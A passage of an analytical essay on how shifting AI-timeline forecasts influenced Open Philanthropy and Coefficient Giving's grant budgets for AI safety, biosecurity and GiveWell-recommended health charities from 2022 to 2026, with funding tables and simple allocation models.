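| 2022 | over 650 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | over 750 | – | – | – | not much above 2022 |
| 2024 | – | 46 | 168 | 30 | at least 198 |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | 157 | 351 | 65 | at least 416 |
| 2026 | about 2,000 (on pace) | – | over 1,000 (on track) | over 150 by September | at least 1,150 |

From 2024 onwards, the last column adds only AI and biosecurity, so it is a minimum. If technical research is part of the wider AI total, as the labels suggest, its share rose from 27% in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Technical grants more than tripled between those years, while the rest of the AI total grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

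By these figures, AI and biosecurity received roughly two-fifths of all giving in 2025 and will receive more than half in 2026 if the year's total is about $2 billion. The longtermist bucket received about 30% of all funding through the end of 2022. In 2018, Karnofsky expected it to get at least half of the capital eventually. It would reach that share about eight years later, and only in a single year's giving.

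The shares are rough, partly because a commitment may cover several years of work, so a jump in commitments can overstate a jump in spending. The shares also include money from other donors, who provided about 15% of funds in 2024 and often care about particular causes. Berger (2025) cautioned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the division of grants among causes therefore reflected the leadership's own recommendations less than it used to.

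### The pause of late 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud scandal in November 2022. His Future Fund had quickly become a major funder of work on AI and pandemics, and it supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. That month Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments. The pause covered AI, biosecurity and efforts to expand the effective altruism community, but staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to pass any new funding bar.

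Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, gave reasons for the pause that do not depend on when transformative AI will arrive. With FTX gone, more projects were competing for Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's own assets had shrunk with the market, especially because Meta's shares had fallen. The field and the foundation's rate of spending were also growing.

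The pause ended around the turn of the year, once staff had a new bar for funding. To set it, Karnofsky and his team leads ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They could rank parts of the same grant differently, since the first $1 million for a project may do much more good than the next.

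They divided the list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. The foundation would now fund grants in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth under some conditions, such as not taking long to investigate. About 40% of the foundation's own longtermist spending in those 18 months fell in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed the new bar.

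Berger later said that a grant for Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, would have failed it. Open Philanthropy had agreed to help buy the building when FTX's promises made money look abundant, and eventually asked the owner, a charity called Effective Ventures, to sell.

The total budget came from a plan to use up the longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky assumed that this capital would be 30–50% of all capital available to Open Philanthropy. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year exhausts it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% exhausts it in 50. He noted that the difference between the two rates was not huge.

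By the same arithmetic, spending 13% a year uses up the money in ten years, and spending 23% uses it up in five. Nora, whose median was five years, might therefore have wanted a budget nearly three times the highest in Karnofsky's range. Actual spending was much lower. It could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace, so it was about 4% of capital a year. At 4%, the money would never run out.

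Karnofsky thought it would be better in theory to estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant and fund the best ones. An AI timeline would be an obvious input to such estimates. But none of the several attempts he had seen had produced recommendations he trusted enough to follow. Timelines could still affect the ranking through grantmakers' intuitions and rough estimates of impact, but they were not explicitly used to set the budget.

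### Why a smaller fortune favoured catastrophic risks

At the end of 2022, staff also began preparing advice for Tuna and Moskovitz on dividing the money between health and catastrophic risks. The foundation's available assets had lost about half their value that year. By March 2024, they had recovered about half of that loss, which left them a quarter below their level at the end of 2021.

Berger explained why staff thought a poorer foundation should cut health grants before its more speculative work on catastrophic risks. They thought that most health grants were close to the bar in cost-effectiveness, while catastrophic-risk grants varied far more. Suppose the bar rises from 10 units of good per dollar to 12. If most health grants do between 9 and 13 units, many that used to pass will now fail. But if catastrophic-risk grants do anything from 1 to 200 units, few will fall between 10 and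 12, so most that used to pass will still pass.

This argument seems to conflict with Karnofsky's ranking, in which the new bar ruled out almost half of recent longtermist spending. Both can be true if the bar rose much more for longtermist grants, or if a few outstanding grants did most of the good. But staff had no good measurements of cost-effectiveness for most catastrophic-risk grants, so the wide spread in cost-effectiveness was also a matter of judgement.

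FTX's collapse was a stronger argument for spending more. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars, and its loss cut the funding that staff expected for catastrophic risks by more than half. Where they lacked clear data, staff assumed logarithmic returns, which make the value of the next dollar inversely proportional to total funding. The collapse therefore more than doubled the estimated value of a marginal grant.

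AI's sudden prominence after ChatGPT appeared affected the decision. Governments were setting up AI safety institutes and passing laws, which made the problem look more tractable. The risks were getting more attention but still little philanthropic money. Berger had also come to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, though some of his colleagues were less surprised because they had already assigned a high probability to such breakthroughs. He was describing how much AI would change the world, not when, but rapid progress is evidence about both.

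When Karnofsky went on leave in 2023, a commenter on *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* asked whether longtermist giving might decrease under Berger. Moskovitz expected it to increase. He thought they were spending too little on existential risk even without longtermist reasoning, because FTX's fund was gone and his own AI timelines had shortened over about five years. Since he and Tuna make the final decision, this is strong evidence that timelines had some influence on spending in 2023. It doesn't show how much, because he also mentioned that the previous year's spending had been below the theoretical budget.

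Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher bar and, if enough grants met it, to try to double its catastrophic-risk spending over the next few years. Staff estimated that the set of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though there were signs that growth was slowing. At the old rate, the set would have more than tripled in three years, so doubling the budget was a fairly cautious aim. If the foundation ran out of grants above the bar, it would have to either lower the bar or move the money to other causes. It had not decided which, and expected to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026.

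### A new name for the bucket

In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Berger said this was because risks from AI and biology weren't only long-term issues. The team that attracts people to the field also used to have the old label in its full name, "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Community Growth*.

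The new name implies little about when AI will become powerful. AI can endanger people alive today only if it becomes powerful in their lifetimes, but Felix, whose median is forty years, expects that too. So the name change doesn't show that timelines had shortened, and it didn't move any money by itself.

### Two slow years

Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grantmaking didn't increase much in 2023 because it had too few staff. Its giving in this area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff had only doubled. Berger concluded that the foundation had hired too slowly, and the foundation began a large hiring round.

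The shortage especially hurt technical AI safety. Berger put that programme's commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million, close to the later figure of $46 million, and called the rate "too slow". He said the main reasons were that qualified senior people were hard to hire and that earlier technical grants had produced disappointing returns.

Berger thought the foundation had been too slow to notice that AI progress was changing those returns. When models were weak, researchers could only speculate about how an advanced system might deceive its overseers or resist being switched off. By 2024, models were capable enough for researchers to test some of these predictions and try out countermeasures. About $25 million of the year's spending went to better tests of what AI agents can do.

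Cotra ran the technical programme until she chose to spend more time tracking AI capabilities and planning for transformative AI to arrive within a few years. A search for a senior outsider to replace her failed, and Peter Favaloro took over in late 2024. Open Philanthropy was taking short timelines seriously in its planning in the same year that its most directly relevant grant programme fell behind. Cotra's forecasts could make technical grants more urgent, but staff still had to find and assess them.

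Nobody had clear responsibility for AI information security either, although the foundation had recognised its importance early. Berger said the foundation had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff for it as well.

In March 2025, Berger said it was a central and open question whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because AI timelines seemed to have shortened. This was a much broader question than how to divide money among causes, because Karnofsky had planned to spend the fortune over decades and it might now be spent much sooner. Berger said the answer depended heavily on finding enough cost-effective opportunities that could absorb the money quickly.

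### Berger's letter of March 2026

Technical grants grew fast once Favaloro's team issued a public call for proposals, through which it aimed to allocate at least $40 million within a few months. By the end of 2025 the programme had committed $157 million across more than 200 grants. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, staff had seen early in the year that better models were making experimental safety research easier. The field had previously lacked promising lines of research, but by then it mainly lacked money and people. The foundation also simplified approval for these grants.

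In the same letter, from March 2026, Berger conceded that people with short timelines had predicted better than he had. He had spent most of his career on health and wellbeing and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He now increasingly saw continued fast progress as the default, partly because of METR's measurements and because AI systems had begun to do large pieces of engineering work. He added in a footnote that expecting a trend to continue in this way can drive a bubble.

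Berger was comparing impressions, without formally scoring anyone's forecasts. His evidence also concerns how quickly AI models improved over a few years. Someone can predict that correctly and still be wrong about when AI will transform the economy, which also depends on regulation, investment and how readily people use the technology. But he had wrongly expected a slowdown several years in a row, so he had good reason to give more weight to the people who disagreed with him.

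He responded by spreading the money. Coefficient Giving had no single theory of how to make AI go well, and supported work that seemed "robustly good across many different futures". Its leaders were paying more attention to short timelines. Zabel was building her team and sorting through projects that could be useful if transformative AI came soon. Preparing for that case had been one of the organisation's goals since early 2025.

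Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who had built Coefficient Giving's timeline models, had all left by then. The organization was now giving more weight to short timelines, and the evidence that Berger cited came from watching AI improve. Berger was glad that research groups elsewhere could take on work like theirs, but he felt a growing need for people who could turn it into grants. For example, a good paper on how AI systems could help with safety research is still a long way from a funding plan. He named rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026.

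He also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, though he hoped it would. Grantmakers could spend their limited time expanding existing organisations or helping create new ones. New organisations take far more work per dollar at first, but might be able to use large sums in 2027 and 2028. If the two aims conflicted, he preferred longer-term growth.

### From the warning to a billion dollars

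Six months later, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its AI commitments for the year. The post about this is unsigned, but its writer began leading the work on AI safety and biosecurity 18 months earlier, which fits Oehlsen, who added AI to her responsibilities in March 2025. The writer's timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue of the leading AI companies and the writer's daily use of AI.

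Much of the increase came from making grants larger. The average technical safety grant in 2025 was under $800,000, and at that size it would take more than 1,200 grants to commit $1 billion. In 2026, by contrast, Coefficient Giving made most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in its history. Some of the money went to:

- Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, which got $160 million, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far;
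- Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, for which grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years;
- Epoch AI, for which they recommended $68 million over three years, more than double its support in the previous four;
- an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, which got an initial $10 million.

Together these come to over $300 million. The Redwood and Epoch AI grants add about $138 million to commitments, but only about $58 million a year to what the two organisations can spend. Part of the $1 billion is therefore for 2027 and later, so a lower total next year would not necessarily mean that interest had fallen.

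Resolution also eases the conflict Berger described in March. He expected new organisations to need a lot of attention before they could use large sums, but Resolution received $160 million at the start. Few founders have the experience to justify that risk, so the grant may not be a model for many others.

The foundation also began making grants much faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. After a project in the spring to speed up the process, staff shortened their investigations and removed steps that delayed grants clearly above the bar for funding. They approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after first speaking to him. Oehlsen insisted that moving money wasn't the goal and that the foundation would keep refusing many good proposals. Outsiders can't yet tell whether shorter investigations have led to worse grants.

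The same post launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. On Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page, the team argues that aviation has accident investigators and medicine has trial regulators, but AI had nothing similar until recently. The team says the bottleneck is top talent. To find founders, it is recruiting talent scouts, holding pitch days and workshops, and paying a bounty for successful referrals.

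Zabel's team is separate from this and plans only for short timelines, while the other AI teams cover particular subjects and hedge across different timelines. Coefficient Giving announced no budget for Zabel's team in either the letter or the September post. Oehlsen thought most of the foundation's AI work would be worth doing even if timelines were long.

### Timelines and other causes

Short timelines clearly mattered in 2026, because the person in charge of the grants named them first among the reasons for urgency. A delay of several months matters much more to someone with Nora's forecast than to someone with Felix's, so short timelines make it reasonable to investigate less carefully in order to decide faster.

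Shorter AI timelines explain other parts of the expansion less well. Project Tailwind is a search for new founders, but Nora would probably prefer established teams to organisations that do not exist yet. Biosecurity commitments in the first eight months of 2026 were five times those of all of 2024, while AI commitments for all of 2026 will be about six times their 2024 level. Shorter timelines can also help the case for biosecurity. But Coefficient Giving was significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals at the same time, and a belief about AI is unlikely to explain all of these increases.

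More money better explains growth in all areas. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025 and Good Ventures' assets at about another $10 billion. The couple want to give away the vast majority of their wealth as quickly as they can, but it keeps growing. If they supplied the whole $2 billion for 2026, they would spend about 9.5% of the combined $21 billion. If other donors gave about as much as they did in 2025, when they contributed over $200 million, the couple would spend about 8.5%.

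That is close to the 8% a year that would use up a fortune in 20 years. Tuna and Moskovitz are in their early forties and have long planned to spend nearly everything in their lifetimes, so they could have chosen this pace without changing their AI timelines. At Nora's pace of 23%, they would be giving nearly $5 billion a year. So the total doesn't look like the budget of someone who expects transformative AI in five years, though the AI part might.

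Coefficient Giving's second reason for urgency was that new donors might soon arrive. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked their arrival to the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith reported an estimate that these listings could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger calculated that if the new donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give around $40 billion a year to all causes.

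The OpenAI Foundation, a large newcomer, had already started giving. It planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026, after about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its priorities include health and "AI resilience", a programme that covers model safety and preparation for biological threats.

Coefficient Giving has treated both the loss of a major funder and the expected arrival of new ones as reasons to spend more. The two arguments are consistent if the second is about timing. The loss of FTX's money made every future dollar for catastrophic risks more valuable. If tens of billions of dollars are coming, later dollars become less valuable, and it makes sense to spend early on organisations that can use the later money well. Oehlsen argued that money today is worth more than money in two years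 because organisations need time to hire and plan.

But the logarithmic rule also implies that if new donors double the expected funding for AI safety, each additional dollar spent there does half as much good. That would be a reason to move some later money from AI to causes the new donors ignore, such as farm animals. A funder can still justify a larger AI budget if it also expects AI soon or finds that research has become more productive, but the new donors alone don't justify one.

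Tractability and staffing best explain the timing. Technical grants tripled in 2025, after staff noticed that better models had made research more productive. The very large commitments of 2026 followed the simpler approval process. A Coefficient Giving hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on very few people to find and check the grants. Oehlsen still called staff time the main limit in September. Such a shortage can keep spending low for years after a funder has changed its mind, so a jump in grants doesn't reliably show when the funder's beliefs changed.

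These causes are also hard to separate because AI progress contributes to several of them. It shortens timelines, makes safety research more productive, and enriches people who own shares in AI companies, including some of the donors. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. By November 2025 his stake was worth an estimated $500 million, and he and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has promised such equity to a malaria charity, so some of the gains may go to other causes.

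A crash in AI valuations would reverse most of these causes. Shortly before Anthropic went public, Chen (2026) suspected in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Moskovitz and other safety funders were heavily exposed to such a crash. They would have less to give just as a slowdown made short timelines less plausible. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might be tolerable because money for AI safety would be less valuable in that case.

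## Did timeline views reach the global health budget?

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. The second of its three reasons for spending faster was rapid progress in AI. This is the clearest public link between a belief about AI and the amount spent on malaria nets and vaccines.

Short AI timelines make AI safety look more urgent, which can shrink the share of the budget left for health, but they can also be a reason to spend that share sooner. Health probably lost some money to AI in 2023 and gained some from faster spending in 2026.

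### What the health bar measures

Coefficient Giving expresses its funding bar for health as a multiple. A grant rated 1x does as much good per dollar as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Staff assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, so giving a dollar to someone who earns $500 a year rates 100x.

Open Philanthropy values a year of healthy life at $100,000. At a bar of 2,000x, each dollar must do $2,000 worth of good, so it will pay up to $50 for a healthy year. At 1,000x it will pay up to $100, so more grants qualify.

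Berger and Favaloro (2022) write in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* that Open Philanthropy would ideally set the bar by ranking every possible health grant of the next 50 years. Such a list is impossible to write, so staff used a rough simulation, which suggested spending 8–10% of the remaining health money each year.

GiveWell's allocation is more sensitive to the bar than most health spending, because its work is easy to scale and many of its grants are close to the bar. In Berger and Favaloro's example, a charity's first $10 million for bed nets might rate 1,100x and its next $10 million 1,000x, because the extra nets would be similar and go to a place with slightly less malaria. A group that researches malaria treatments might drop from 2,000x to 500x, because it can't find enough specialists to hire.

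### From $500 million a year to $100 million

| Announced | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations | Health bar | Most it would pay for a healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $300 million for 2021; tentatively $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023 | – | – |
| July 2022 | $350 million for 2022 | 1,100x–1,200x | $83–$91 |
| October 2023 | $300 million over three years | just over 2,000x | about $50 |
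| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | about 2,000x | about $50 |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026, including the $175 million | about 1,000x | about $100 |

Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, explained that the foundation made its 2021 plans because GiveWell was finding many more good opportunities and the foundation's assets had grown. Staff had also raised the value they put on saving lives, and they expected other donors to give more to similar work in future. That expectation became the most important reason in 2026.

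The stock market then fell, and by July 2022 the foundation's available assets were down about 40%. It allocated $350 million for the year instead of $500 million, and would have cut more if GiveWell had not been on track to find at least $600 million of strong opportunities, up from the roughly $430 million staff had expected.

The larger reduction came in October 2023. In *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, Berger and Oehlsen (2023) committed $300 million over three years, an annual rate that GiveWell (2023) compared to 2020's. They gave three reasons for the higher funding bar that led to the reduction. First, assets were still about a third below their level at the end of 2021. Second, new programmes, such as one on air quality in South Asia, had found better uses for the same money. Third, the foundation was reconsidering how to divide its resources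 between health and catastrophic risks, which left less for health than staff had expected.

The foundation could easily cut its funding for GiveWell because GiveWell had many other donors, and because the foundation had already promised about three-quarters of its other projected health spending for 2024 to programme officers.

Berger and Oehlsen attributed the review of the two portfolios to the fall in assets, more opportunities in catastrophic risks, and "events in the world". They did not mention AI timelines, but Moskovitz said that year that his timelines had shortened and that he expected more spending on existential risk, so a belief about AI probably reduced GiveWell's funding. A commenter on Berger and Oehlsen's announcement asked whether the foundation had changed its priorities or had only been waiting for good catastrophic-risk grants to appear. Either would have raised the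 bar for health grants, though the second would not have required anyone to change their mind.

### The renewal that owed nothing to AI

Berger and Oehlsen had warned that the 2023 commitment might be their last large one to GiveWell, and GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (December 2025) extended it for another year. Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. The bar for funding barely fell, though, because new funds for economic growth and lead poisoning had created more good ways to spend the money.

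The biggest reason for the renewal was a correction to the factor Coefficient Giving's staff use to convert between GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates and their own. They need this factor because GiveWell measures grants against cash transfers to very poor people. In 2025, researchers from both organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's researchers rated their own organisation's grants about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's researchers did. Staff gave both views equal weight and raised the correction in GiveWell's favour from 1.18 to 1.6.

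They also found that better health made up about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, not 50%, and Coefficient Giving weights health more heavily than GiveWell does. Together the two changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. AI timelines were not among the reasons for the renewal. The estimates behind it are uncertain enough that rechecking the units could determine whether GiveWell got another large commitment.

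### Three reasons for a billion dollars

Seven months later, the commitment was nearly six times as large. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called the increase a one-off surge. The first reason it gave was the expectation of more money in future from Good Ventures and others.

If other donors will give much more later, a funder with money now should spend it before they do. Suppose, using invented figures, that other donors will give $1 billion to global health this year and $3 billion next year, and that Good Ventures has $2 billion to spend over the two years. If it spends half each year, the totals are $2 billion and $4 billion. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar this year then does twice as much good as an extra dollar next year. Good Ventures would do more good by spending it all this year, which would bring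 both totals to $3 billion. Spending now also gives grantees time to grow before the larger sums arrive, as it does in AI safety.

Coefficient Giving warned that the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and might never come. It did not name the assets. Shares in AI companies are the most likely candidate, given donors' hopes for the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, AI affects the leading reason too, but through wealth. Someone could expect those shares to make many people rich without expecting transformative AI within ten years.

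The second reason was that AI capabilities were advancing quickly and might be transformative in the coming years. Coefficient Giving called this a secondary factor.

Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster came third. Staff now deferred to it more, because they expected more funding later.

These are reasons to spend faster on health in general, but GiveWell got so much of the increase mainly because its marginal grants still looked better than Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving's bar of 1,000x equals roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell had lowered its threshold only from 8x to 6x. GiveWell can also distribute a large sum without much work by Coefficient Giving's staff.

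GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains the organization's expansion without appealing to AI. It cites a research team that had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years, a search for larger grants, and urgent gaps left by foreign aid cuts. GiveWell had committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Like Coefficient Giving, it anticipated substantial new donations.

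In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) extended the surge to the rest of the health portfolio. It also invited proposals for new funds that could eventually absorb $100 million or more from other donors. It repeated the argument about future funding but left out the one about AI timelines, which fits the July ranking of AI as a supporting reason.

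### Why expecting AI favours spending sooner

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, "if navigated safely", could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health giving. Money spent before then would then do more good than money saved for afterward. Transformative AI is therefore a factor in a global health calculation, even though a 2018 footnote allowed near-termist staff to leave out radical transformations.

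The value of waiting to spend health money depends on both how likely safe transformative AI is and when it might arrive. Suppose that $100 grows to $163 in ten years, and that a dollar does only a fifth as much good once such AI has arrived. Someone who thinks the AI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, with half of that chance falling within ten years, would see a 25% chance that it arrives before the money is spent. On those assumptions, waiting ten years to spend the $100 would do as much expected good as spending about $130 today.

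If she becomes 80% confident that it will arrive eventually, the value of waiting drops to $111. It also drops to $111 if she stays at 50% but decides that four-fifths of that chance falls within ten years. If she makes both changes, waiting is worth $79, so she should spend the $100 now.

The argument for spending early depends more on poor people sharing in the new wealth than on AI being safe. If AI killed everyone, saved money would help nobody, while a bed net delivered this year would have protected a child for a while, which is an even stronger reason to spend early. But if AI enriched the countries that own it and destroyed the export jobs that poorer countries rely on, a dollar might do more good afterwards than before. A higher probability of transformative AI would then favour saving.

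The argument also assumes a fixed amount of money. If a foundation's investments rose sharply as AI advanced, it would have more to give when each dollar did less good. In the example above, assets that grew an extra fivefold when AI arrived would fully offset the loss. Good Ventures and the donors it expects to follow may well hold such assets, which would make their reason for spending sooner weaker than that of a charity that holds its savings in cash.

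The fall in the bar also doesn't show how much of it was due to AI. Suppose a funder has $10 billion to spend evenly over 20 years, earns no interest, and faces the same diminishing returns as before. If it decides that health grants will be useful for only ten more years, it doubles its annual spending and its bar falls by half, say from 2,000x to 1,000x. The bar would fall just as far if the funder kept the 20 years and learned that it had $20 billion. Coefficient Giving's bar fell by half after it had received both kinds of news, a shorter horizon and more money.

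### Two forecasts and one budget

According to the July post, the two decision-makers, Berger and Reid (who runs the health side), "do not have the same timelines". The post added that the implications for health work were "more nuanced" than for AI work.

Two people who disagree about when AI will arrive can still agree on a budget if other reasons support it. Suppose new donors will halve the good done by each later dollar. The $163 from the earlier example is then worth about $81 today, even if AI never arrives. Felix would spend now for that reason alone, and Nora would do so with more conviction. Neither would have to adopt the other's forecast or ask for a separate budget. Something like this probably happened between Berger and Reid, since the main reason for the surge did not depend on either man's timeline.

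AI timelines were therefore an input to the global health budget, but a fairly weak one. Reid and Berger could agree to spend faster without agreeing to spend $1 billion. Coefficient Giving did not disclose which of them expects transformative AI sooner, how far apart they are, or whether anyone combined their forecasts. It also did not estimate how much of the extra $825 million was due to the AI argument. If Reid alone would have chosen $900 million and Berger $1.1 billion, their disagreement hardly mattered, but if the figures were $400 million and $1.6 billion, at least one of their forecasts had a large effect on the budget.

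Coefficient Giving was more open about another disagreement between Berger and Reid. Berger saw GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification alongside the organisation's riskier bets on policy and research. Reid thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already captured those benefits. In December, staff had linked Berger's view to the "straightforward charity" bucket of 2018 and expected GiveWell to get a little over 10% of the year's giving, close to the old guideline. The July increase took GiveWell far beyond that share, so diversification can explain little of the increase.

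### Health work for a transformed world

Spending sooner leaves most programmes as they were. In its *Request for Proposals* for "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI", Coefficient Giving asks what should change besides the timing, and acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. Deena Mousa, a programme officer who helps choose causes for the health portfolio, announced the call, which closed on August 21.

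Coefficient Giving expected to allocate $10–30 million, in grants that would usually last up to two years. It wanted work suited to several possible futures:

- AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and the delays move to regulators and to delivery in poor countries.
- AI speeds up the design of drugs much more than clinical trials or manufacturing, so trial sites in poorer countries become valuable and need to be built early.
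- Economic growth explodes, which makes it technically possible to end poverty quickly, but nobody has arranged for the poor to receive the gains.
- Automation takes over call centres and outsourced programming, and closes a route by which poor countries have grown richer.

The last two are the cases in which spending health money early could be a mistake. Coefficient Giving planned to act on AI timelines by making different bets for different outcomes, without trying to decide which outcome was most likely. But a five-year project to build trial sites suits Felix's forecast better than Nora's.

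The suggested projects range from a short report on bottlenecks in drug development to a new organisation that would advise global health funders on accelerated medical research. One is a study of how cost-effectiveness estimates should change in a world with transformative AI, including the weight given to health relative to income, and its results could eventually change the funding bar. The call excludes catastrophic risks, which have their own fund, and projects that only use AI as a tool in clinics or schools.

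Even at $30 million, the call would cost 3% of what GiveWell's recommendations received that year. So far, Coefficient Giving's belief in transformative AI has changed how quickly it gives to health causes far more than what it funds.

### Should the money have gone to AI instead?

Some critics publicly called the increase a mistake. They expected donations to AI safety, biosecurity and several other fields to do much more good over the next ten years than donations to global health. Someone with Nora's views might wonder why a funder that expects AI to reduce the need for health giving would not spend the money on AI safety, since the whole benefit depends on it.

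The usual reply is that the two causes weren't competing for the same money. Coefficient Giving was already on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, where it lacked staff time rather than money, while GiveWell has its own researchers. So refusing GiveWell the $825 million would not have produced another $825 million of good AI grants by December.

This argument is convincing for 2026 but weaker over a longer period. Coefficient Giving could have kept the money and spent it on AI safety in 2028, after hiring more people. Someone with very short timelines would not want to wait that long, and someone who expects many new AI donors would value the later grants less. The critics' case is strongest if transformative AI is some years away and the new donors never appear.

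Events in 2023 also showed that health and catastrophic risks compete for funding when assets fall. Growing budgets hid this conflict in 2026, but the growth depended on expectations that Coefficient Giving considered fragile. It estimated future health funding by multiplying three very uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share donors would give away soon, and the share of those gifts that would go to health. It thought this funding was as likely to be far larger than expected as to be low or zero. If it is low, Good Ventures will have spent heavily on nets and vaccines before having to choose between the two causes again.

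## Would separate budgets for short and long timelines have worked better?

Open Philanthropy could have reserved part of its AI budget for work that is useful only if transformative AI comes soon, regardless of how soon its leaders expected it in a given year. This would probably have helped little. A small permanent team planning for short timelines would have helped more, because the foundation had too few grantmakers, and hiring them takes longer than moving money.

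### One hundred million dollars

Suppose the foundation has $100 million for two kinds of AI project. One kind is useful only if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and the other only if it arrives later. If Karnofsky's 2016 guess that ten times the money does twice the good holds at every scale, then

Expected good = c × v × S^0.301 + (1 − c) × w × L^0.301

where S and L are the sums spent on short-timeline and long-timeline projects, c is the credence in arrival within ten years, and v and w measure how much good each kind does if it turns out to be useful. The total is highest when

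S / L = (c × v / ((1 − c) × w))^1.43

The exponent is 1 / (1 − 0.301). The table compares this rule with two kinds of separate budget. One gives short-timeline projects a share equal to the credence, and the other fixes their share at 30%.

| Credence in short timelines | Value of short-timeline projects, if useful | Share under a single estimate | Share proportional to credence | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
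| 30% | same as long-timeline projects | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | same as long-timeline projects | 64% | 60% | 30% |
| 30% | three times as high | 59% | 30% | 30% |

The expected good differs only slightly between the rules, even though they divide the money very differently. At 60% credence in short timelines, the fixed budget gives short-timeline projects less than half of what the single estimate would, yet it loses only about 5% of the expected good. When short-timeline projects are three times as valuable, it loses about 4%. Giving one side nothing is a much worse mistake. A foundation with 60% credence in short timelines would lose about half the expected good if it spent everything on long-timeline projects.

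These results depend on a very rough curve. Karnofsky's guess was for budgets in the tens of millions of dollars a year, and extending it to smaller budgets implies that the first $1 million does a quarter as much good as the whole $100 million. If ten times the money did five times the good, the single estimate would give short-timeline projects 6%, 79% and 70% in the three cases, and the fixed budget would lose about 11% in the second case.

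Projects also don't divide neatly into those for short timelines and those for long ones. MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, grew out of a small side project and took years to reach its present size, so an early grant to it looked like a bet on long timelines. By 2026 it was training people a funder with short timelines would want to hire.

### Letting the money follow the forecast

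The strongest reason to use a single estimate is that the arrival date is a factual question, and evidence about it accumulates. Suppose the foundation's credence in short timelines rises from 30% to 60% because AI systems improve faster than it expected. If the short-timeline budget stays fixed at 30%, the last dollar spent on it now does 2.7 times as much expected good as the last dollar spent on long-timeline projects. Anyone who accepts the new credence should want to move money to short-timeline projects, even if they had argued for the old one.

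A funder using a single estimate can still support projects for both short and long timelines. When returns diminish this steeply, short-timeline projects get 23% of the money at 30% credence, even without a separate budget. At very low credences, though, they get almost nothing. At 5% they would get about $1.5 million, which might be too little to build a serious programme.

It is also hard to say who would own a short-timeline budget. Someone who gives animals no weight has no reason to spend her budget on hens. But Nora, whose median is five years, thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI takes longer. If five years separated short-timeline projects from long-timeline ones, and both kinds were equally valuable, she would split her money evenly between them. Even the person with the shortest timeline wouldn't want to spend the whole budget on short-timeline work, so the foundation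 would have to reserve it for that type of project.

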